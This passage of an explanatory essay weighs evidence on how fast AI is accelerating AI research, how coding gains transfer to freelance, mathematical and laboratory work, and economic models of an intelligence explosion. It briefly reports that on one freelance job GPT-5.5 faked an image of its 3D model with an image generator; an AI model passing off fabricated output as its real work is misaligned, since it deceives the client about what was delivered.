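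For its overall estimate, METR also considered evidence it could not publish. Most staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x.

METR then had to work out how much of this acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez adds in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The scores also began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which suggested that AI was responsible. Researchers told METR that they could now give Claude many ideas to try and see which ones worked.

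METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace of progress by about 1.8x, close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues inferred. A 1.8x speedup corresponds to an uplift of about 2.9x for Anthropic's researchers under Greenblatt's rule. Kwa had estimated 2.5x for the spring, when the models were weaker, so the two estimates are fairly consistent, though both depend on guesses. An uplift of 12x would have sped up research almost fourfold, more than METR considered likely even from all causes combined.

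Most of this speed-up came from people working with AI, though researchers described early signs that AI could soon contribute to the most important parts of training by itself. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year, according to company figures cited by Rodriguez.

### How solid the factor of two is

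The redactions that METR disclosed mean readers have to trust its judgement on the points where the published evidence is weakest. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining what drove the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That is a coherent reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes the 80% figure almost impossible for outsiders to check.

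The index result, which METR could publish, depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis choices gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4x. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent improvement look larger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

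Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4x, using a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argued that after accounting for that jump, the underlying trend steepened much less. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the index. This is true, but readers would have to rely on evidence they can't see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

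The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Suppose Anthropic would normally have gained ten points a year on some index but gained only seven before October 2025. A rise to 13.3 points a year would then be 1.9 times the old rate but only 1.3 times the normal one. METR lists a slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high, and Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

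OpenAI's figures give this explanation some support. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. Epoch AI's figure for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, and its researchers also use agents all day. The comparison is rough because the indexes differ and the periods overlap, but the difference seems far smaller than a doubling.

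Analysts also disagree about what caused the acceleration. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. METR ruled out only one such input, the growth of training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data or staff. METR, unlike the economists, had internal figures on several of these, but outsiders cannot compare the two analyses.

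All these estimates describe tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. METR warns that progress on messier work may have sped up less. It also gives reasons its figure could be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces METR's summary in German, includes evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, AI's benchmark scores have not risen much faster than before, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

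Anthropic's statements moved toward METR's conclusion over the autumn. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. METR used figures from that version to calculate a factor of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators, though Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its line of two years' progress in one year.

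The exact threshold matters for Anthropic's safety commitments but much less for forecasts, because all of these margins of error are too wide to distinguish 1.9x from 2.1x. Whether the true figure is nearer 1.4x or 2x matters more for forecasts, and the public evidence alone is consistent with either.

### What OpenAI and Google record about whole tasks

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published a record of how often agents finish real research tasks of different lengths. The first figures, published in September 2026, covered January to July, and a November update extended them to October with a revised method. Naam used these data to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work.

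Naam estimated that agents at OpenAI have an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning they complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. The figure for Google was about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He then converted the models' scores on the capabilities index into the 80% time horizons that METR's tasks would imply. These were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the first estimates. The gap at OpenAI is five doublings, which would take a year and a half to close at METR's fast rate and almost three years at the slow one.

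Naam's figure of 16 minutes is more generous to the AI than OpenAI's own, because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The last two rows below come from fitting a curve like METR's to the first two rows, with tasks of two to four hours counted as just under three hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as just under six.

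| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

So Naam's number is roughly consistent with OpenAI's data. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, between METR's fast and slow rates, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam emphasises the slow growth at 80%, and someone who looked only at 50% would have concluded that OpenAI's records roughly matched METR's trend, at a lower level. The 80% figures are less trustworthy here because they lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range, though Naam also found much slower growth at 80% than the benchmark trend predicts.

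The 80% horizon is also short because, as with METR's tasks, the average mixes work agents do well with work they do badly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The tasks also changed over the year. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If researchers learned to pick tasks that suited the AI, success rates would rise even if the AI hadn't improved. They may also have delegated harder or vaguer tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The published rates don't distinguish between these effects.

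METR had already accepted that its task times are too long for an expert who knows the project, perhaps by a factor of up to ten. If the factor is ten, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale, and Naam's factor of 33 would fall to about three.

The nine-hour figure in Naam's comparison is also uncertain, because it was converted from an index score, and such conversions had varied widely for Mythos Preview. METR's measured 80% horizon for that model was just over three hours, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. OpenAI's October models were newer, so the true gap was probably larger. Differences between experts and newcomers could explain most of the gap, but METR's chart would then still be a poor measure of what AI can do for an expert.

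Naam therefore gives strong evidence against the common inference that an AI with a nine-hour horizon on benchmarks can be left to do a day's work at an AI company. His claim that AI is improving much more slowly than forecast is less well supported, because it depends on the choice of 80% and on a few months of data from a changing mix of tasks.

### Faster research without reliable agents

At first sight it seems odd that AI could double the pace of research at one company while agents at another fail at more than half of three-hour tasks. But an agent doesn't have to be reliable to save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and it takes 20 minutes to brief an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole job by hand. With a success rate *q*, the average time in hours is

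$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 3(1-q)$$

At OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, this comes to just under two hours, an uplift of 1.5x. At the March rate of 23%, the uplift would have been only 1.1x. Agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, and at that rate the uplift would be 3.1x. An agent can still be worth using when its horizon is far too short for the task, as long as a failed attempt wastes little time.

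The result depends heavily on how long checking takes. If it took an hour and a half instead of 20 minutes, delegating the task would take slightly longer on average than doing it by hand, even at 46%. OpenAI's researchers complain that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. But a failed attempt often produces something useful, and a researcher can do other work while the agent runs. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were sometimes running at least four agents at once.

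OpenAI's researchers value its AI agents highly, even though the agents often need human help on longer tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* notes that in OpenAI's September data, tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention more than half the time.

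Output per person has risen at OpenAI too. Code per contributor was several times its pre-2025 level, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August. OpenAI linked the record to both its coding agents and more available compute, so the increase can't all be credited to AI. More experiments also don't guarantee faster progress, since many may test poor ideas.

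People still supply most of the good ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of those working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training credited people with all the ideas they named.

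Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answer with the human's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These scores suggest that newer models choose next steps better than older ones, as judged by Claude. They don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

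METR's and Naam's findings are therefore compatible as descriptions of late 2026. People were directing AI through many short pieces of work, and research sped up even though AI completed few long projects without them. But the two findings support different expectations about what comes next. If Anthropic's gains come mainly from assistance, they may level off once people spend nearly all their time choosing tasks, briefing agents and checking results, unless agents take over some of that work. The slow growth of Naam's 80% horizon suggests this will take a while, though the quarter of research that Claude was already doing from start to finish at Anthropic suggests it could happen sooner. Anthropic has not published success rates by task length comparable to OpenAI's, which would show whether its agents are more reliable or its researchers count projects they supervised as Claude's own.

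## Whether progress in coding carries over to other work

If coding is a fair sample of general ability, models that improve at coding should also improve at other work at a similar pace, even if they started at a lower level there.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses nine existing benchmarks for which many models already had public scores. It covers science questions, mathematics, programming, computer use, video and driving, with some data on simulated robot arms. METR estimated how long each problem would take a person, then fitted the same kind of curve it uses for software tasks. Some of the human times were rough estimates. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. For competitive programming, he based his estimate on how long such problems had taken him when he was preparing for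 job interviews.

Time horizons grew at broadly similar rates across domains, but their lengths differed widely. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put computer use about two years behind. The fastest growth was on mock papers for the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, where the horizon doubled about every three months, or grew about 16-fold a year. The slowest was in Tesla's self-driving software, where it doubled about every 20 months, or grew about 1.5-fold a year.

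METR did not find growth that was clearly slower than exponential in any domain. But only computer use started from a very short horizon, so METR couldn't tell whether AI's weak areas usually catch up. The benchmarks also cover only a small part of the economy. They test hardly any of the main skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

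Computer use has improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks. Models may have lagged for the fairly simple reason that they often clicked on the wrong spot. This happened in more than three-quarters of the 550 failures examined on the original OSWorld, often after the model had planned the right steps. A company can fix a weakness like that quickly once it works on it, and the weakness is poor evidence of how well the model reasons.

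### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, because it consists of jobs that people have been paid to do. The team recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each sample includes the brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished product. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding a few from elsewhere, the team had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

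The team left out physical work, teamwork, anything that required talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also left out back-end programming, which was hard to judge on its web-based platform. The index therefore contains little of the kind of programming found in METR's tasks, which makes it a better test of whether coding ability carries over to other work.

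Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Judges agreed 94.4% of the time in the original study, but that is weak evidence of reliability when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

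| Model | Results published | Projects judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best agent went from about six acceptable projects to 99 in just over a year. Part of the gain came from more generous test conditions. The original agents could spend at most $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent also had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* adds that a second agent now inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

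Even so, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects looks a lot like an earlier rise in coding. The best SWE-bench score went from 2% in October 2023 to about 64% in April 2025, though the later score is for the cleaned-up set of problems. On a standard S-curve, the two rises show about the same improvement per month. So freelance work seems to have followed coding at a similar pace, about two years later, much as METR found for computer use.

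The failures are mostly in visual and interactive work. In 2025, judges marked 46% of the AI deliverables as poor and 36% as incomplete, with faults such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures in architecture and game development to agents' inability to check their work by viewing or playing it.

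In July, Fable 5 did better at this kind of work but still failed. The Center for AI Safety showed Fable 5's attempts at an engagement ring, an animated advertisement and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and considered none of them good enough to deliver. On the bathroom job, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and then faked the picture of it with an image generator. Transcribing music and playtesting real-time games were also still out of reach. Anthropic's table doesn't break down Fable 5.2's 41.3% by type of project, so it doesn't show which of these failures remain.

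Nobody can translate these scores into a time horizon. That measure is useful for coding because longer coding tasks tend to be harder, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything slightly better. An agent might finish a day's worth of digital art in minutes and still be unable to transcribe a short piece of music. METR had the same trouble with video, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Forecasters who expect AI to reach a one-month horizon in software therefore can't assume that it will also manage a month of design work.

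Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that projects like those in the index are too well defined and self-contained for success to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. For example, a freelance architect also has to find out what the client wants, which may take several meetings, but the index supplies a finished brief.

### Mathematics

AI has progressed even more dramatically in mathematics than in software. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude and published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it is correct. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge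 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he started from a simplified case and guided the work to its counterpart in the real problem, and that Claude then supplied many of the ideas that finished the proof.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four.

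Many of the results came from one model. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of them. OpenAI did not release a list of the problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* points out. Such a list would have shown the limits of the model's mathematical ability.

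Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which might seem to suit AI because a computer can search for a single case that breaks a general claim. djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the top 300 problems, and that share was slightly lower than the one among human results over the past decade.

Strong mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so it's hard to dismiss the models as good only at programming. But mathematics is the field most like programming. A computer can check a proof as it can check code, so an AI company can grade huge numbers of attempts without paying mathematicians to read them. A proof in Lean is a kind of program, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that people soon cut the Riemann proof down to 76,000 lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods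 behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test". If he is right, the proof is a poor guide to how AI will do at architecture, where a client has to judge the plans.

Machine checking also has a limit, because Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' agents sometimes produced valid proofs of problems that had been mistranslated into Lean. Even imperfect checking helps, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the three October papers OpenAI had to withdraw all came from a group without Lean proofs.

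Counting solved problems is also much easier than judging what the solutions are worth. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the number of new papers doubled in some areas of mathematics in less than a year, but METR found AI's contribution hard to value. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

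Similarly, in computer security, the number of known software flaws has risen sharply in 2026, partly because of AI, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly. An AI can run a test to confirm that a flaw is real, but a real flaw may still be unimportant.

### Roads, robots and laboratories

If easy checking explains much of the progress in coding, AI should improve more slowly where a test takes months or can break something. The 20-month doubling time for Tesla's self-driving software fits that prediction, and it is the only one of METR's trends that comes from real use instead of a benchmark. METR counted an hour of driving as a success if the driver never had to take over. But Tesla's software is a separate system from the language models that write code, so its slow progress is poor evidence about what those models can learn. METR also thinks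 the robotaxi company Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

Language models have improved quickly at controlling simulated robots. On the RoboDojo Sim test, which Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. A simulator can score an attempt immediately and start again, much as a test suite does for code. With a real robot, someone has to put the objects back on the table after each attempt, and sometimes repair the arm. The simulated scores would be good evidence of progress in physical work if performance on real robots rose with them, but the scores alone don't show that it does.

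Laboratory research has a similar split between work on a computer and work at the bench. Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to do parts of drug design about ten times as fast. On Anthropic's 24-hour test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, the score rose from 79.1% with Mythos 5.1 to 85.1% with Mythos 5.2. But a laboratory still has to make and test each protein, and a drug then has to go through years of trials in people. These steps limit how soon AI can produce new medicines, even if it is excellent at biology. If design took up a tenth of a drug project, for example, doing it ten times as fast would shorten the project by only 9%.

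Defector suggests that AI advances faster in sciences that rely more on deduction and less on experiment. Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science have changed most, and results in physics are mixed. Its example is an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is weak evidence, since physicists have been failing at the same problem for decades. The general pattern is plausible, but slow experiments don't mean that AI is bad at science, since it could be excellent at choosing experiments and still have to wait for the results.

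### General progress or easy checking

Comparing what improves between a company's successive models is one way to separate the two explanations. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 cover several kinds of work. Because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, the last column gives the change in the odds, which are the number of successes per failure.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change in odds |
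|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9x |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 3.4x |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2x |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 2.6x |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0x |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8x |
| Office work (AA-Briefcase, rubric score) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1.2x |

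Coding improved less than most of the other work here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are mainly getting better at programming while other work lags further behind. The freelance projects are especially informative because automated systems grade them poorly. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed two to three times as many of the newest models' projects as people did. Easy checking therefore can't fully explain the rise on the index.

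But the three largest gains were all on tests that depend heavily on understanding images or space, so they may come from one improvement in vision rather than a rise in general ability. The office-work score barely changed. Anthropic also chose which tests to publish, and the same improvement in a model can raise scores more on some tests than on others.

The evidence best fits a mixture of broad improvement and easy checking. Broad improvement explains why so many scores rise together, as they also do on the capabilities index. Differences in how easily work can be checked explain why AI's abilities are so uneven, with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis a few months after Fable 5 failed to design an acceptable ring. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations also fits, since nobody can check such a design quickly. Another possibility is that AI companies train their models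 on whatever kinds of work people have started to measure. In that case, coding scores would be a poor guide to any field that no company had decided to train on.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale could test whether coding progress carries over to other work by publishing each model's success rate for every category of freelance project. If animation and architecture are catching up with data charts, which an agent can check by running code, ability is spreading. If nearly all the new successes are in projects like the charts, an agent's ability to check its work matters more. Targeted training could confuse that result, so forecasters also need a kind of work that is slow to judge and that no company trains models to do. Designing evaluations for METR would be suitable if companies didn't train models for it. A few useful designs from the next generation of models would be good evidence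 of general progress. If models had still produced none after the coding horizon had doubled several more times, coding would look like a poor indicator of general ability.

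## Arguments over whether better coding leads to transformative AI

Even if coding is a poor sample of AI's general ability, better coding could still lead to transformative AI, because AI companies build AI by writing software. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI will do all the coding at a leading AI company.
2. AI will then choose experiments and interpret results at least as well as the best human researchers.
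3. AI progress will speed up greatly, because better AI does better research, which produces still better AI.
4. Faster progress will yield AI that outperforms people at most work.
5. Such AI will change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a 33% chance. The chance of transformative AI could be higher, since AI might come to outperform people even if progress continues at today's pace.

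*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defends the third premise. Its authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It focuses mainly on a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, in which automated research compresses years of AI progress into months by improving software, without extra chips.

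Chan and colleagues start from the number of automated researchers an AI company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models in one research benchmark used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days per day, at a company that employs at most thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for this estimate being ten times too high or too low. It also depends on expert-level AI costing no more to run than today's models, and agents that keep checking their work could easily use more tokens.

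### Whether coding is too narrow

When METR published its first chart in March 2025, many people read it as a forecast of when AGI would arrive. METR had written that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argued that this is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. METR's longer tasks were less messy than work such as writing a good research paper, which would score between 9 and 15 on METR's 16-point messiness scale. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Newman also doubted that AI's other skills would improve as fast as its coding. Solar panels, transistors and wind turbines all get cheaper as factories make more of them, but at different rates, and AI's skills may also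 improve at different rates.

Newman also took the chart as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That argument has held up poorly, because the time horizon has since grown about twice as fast as the trend he was looking at. His main point is still a good objection to treating a month-long coding horizon as AGI. It is a weaker objection to the five premises, which only require AI to become good at AI research and its successors to do the rest.

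Yarrow Bouchard, who in October 2025 put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, makes a more basic objection. Bouchard defines generality as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than having many skills. A person can learn a new video game in a few minutes. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level at the strategy game StarCraft II, first had to imitate 971,000 human games, or roughly 18 years of continuous play. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard argues that the same method would not produce an AI researcher, because AI research offers neither a huge stock of human examples nor short tasks that a computer can grade.

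Someone replied in the same online debate that a superhuman coder could be fairly narrow and still speed up AI progress, and that a superhuman AI researcher would have to be broader but not fully general. This seems right, and it protects the first three premises. A system that needs thousands of examples to learn a new game can still write the software for an experiment. Bouchard's description of AI research also looks too pessimistic now. AI companies have detailed records of their own work, and Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the result improved.

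Bouchard's objection to premise 4, that faster progress will yield AI better than people at most work, is harder to answer. Bouchard thinks that AI can't invent AGI until people have invented an AI that can invent things, and that the language models of 2025 had produced no important new ideas. Bouchard said a model would count as having a novel idea if it could read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs when asked. A year later, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems, and these papers appear to meet Bouchard's test, although OpenAI chose the problems. So language models can invent things, at least where a computer can check the result.

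*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the narrowness objection that this does not answer. It separates the abilities AI needs to improve its own algorithms from those that matter in the wider economy. The feedback in premise 3 requires only the first kind. An AI company could therefore keep improving its training code while its models improved no faster at management or nursing, perhaps because there is little good data on that work. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry about biology, where checking a model's answers may require slow and expensive experiments.

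Narrowness is therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI will speed up AI research, but it is a good reason not to assume that premise 4 follows from premise 3. Recent gains in freelance work and computer use suggest that progress spreads to other kinds of work, but unevenly.

### Abilities that today's models lack

Bouchard also lists problems that researchers would have to solve before AGI, including continual learning, data efficiency and reliability. Premise 4 could fail if any of these remains unsolved. But if AI can do AI research without one of these abilities, automated researchers might be able to develop it. The objection is much stronger for an ability that AI research requires.

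*Continual learning* means learning on the job. A language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so it doesn't gain experience the way an employee does. For research, notes may be an adequate substitute. In a recent test of research judgement, described below, models designed one experiment after another for up to five days, using notes and reports of earlier results. An AI company can also train new lessons into its next model. That would be too slow for a job that requires learning a particular client's habits within days, but it is probably adequate for AI research. Automated researchers could then work on continual learning themselves.

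*Data efficiency* is the problem AlphaStar illustrates. One answer is that AI is fast and cheap enough to make up for learning inefficiently. This works where practice is quick, as in mathematics and coding, but not where each example takes a month in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues also cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. Still, data efficiency is a good target for automated research because a research team can measure how much a model learns from a fixed set of data. It therefore isn't obvious that data efficiency has to improve before research can be automated.

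Reliability matters less in research than in many other jobs, because a researcher can throw away failed attempts. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only 35% of the time. But if a researcher needs just one good idea, and each attempt has a 10% chance of producing one, ten attempts will produce at least one 65% of the time. An AI that is too unreliable to drive a car could therefore be a productive researcher, provided that it or someone else notices the failures.

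That proviso is serious. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. A bug that nobody notices can make a bad idea look good, and later experiments may build on that idea. So AI research needs some reliability first, although less than driving or accounting does.

Bouchard thinks that AGI will require a new approach, and that seven years is too short for one to go from its first papers to a working system. Another participant in the debate, who also doubts that language models will lead to AGI, replied that in 2018 the approach behind today's models was little more than a few papers. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. One example can't show that the next approach will develop as quickly, but it makes it hard to justify being nearly certain that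 it won't.

AI does not seem to need any of the three abilities in full before it can automate AI research. The most likely exception is judgement about which problems matter, which is part of research taste.

### When feedback grows and when it dies out

AI could help to improve AI without premise 3 being true. Suppose a new idea makes AI software 10% more efficient. The better AI helps researchers find further improvements worth 6%, those lead to another 3.6%, and so on. Each round is 60% as large as the one before, so the total levels off at 25%. If the first 10% had instead led to a further 12%, the next round would be 14.4%, and each round after that would be larger than the last.

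Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this feedback by multiplying three numbers: how much extra research improves software, how much better AI raises research output, and how much better software improves AI. They put the first at about 1. For the third they use 6.5, on a scale tied to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Feedback sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

$$1 \times \text{gain in research output per index point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

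So a one-point rise in the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each one-point rise has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, which gives a feedback strength of about 0.6, as in the first example. They think the figure has been rising. But their estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own uplift, which tend to be too high, so the true figure could well be lower.

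Feedback would be stronger if AI did all the research. Doubling software efficiency would then let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The strength of the feedback would depend only on the *returns to research effort*, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

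Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives his own estimate of *r* and compares it with published ones:

| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
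| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. That estimate and the second one for computer vision come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their data come from years in which companies were also rapidly adding computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to research may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's first stage of training, which would make them too low.

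Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how fast an explosion could be. They write the growth of software quality *A* as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is software quality, *E* is research labour, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. The returns *r* are *λ* divided by *β*. Under full automation, *E* grows in step with *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ* − *β*. With the average values, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

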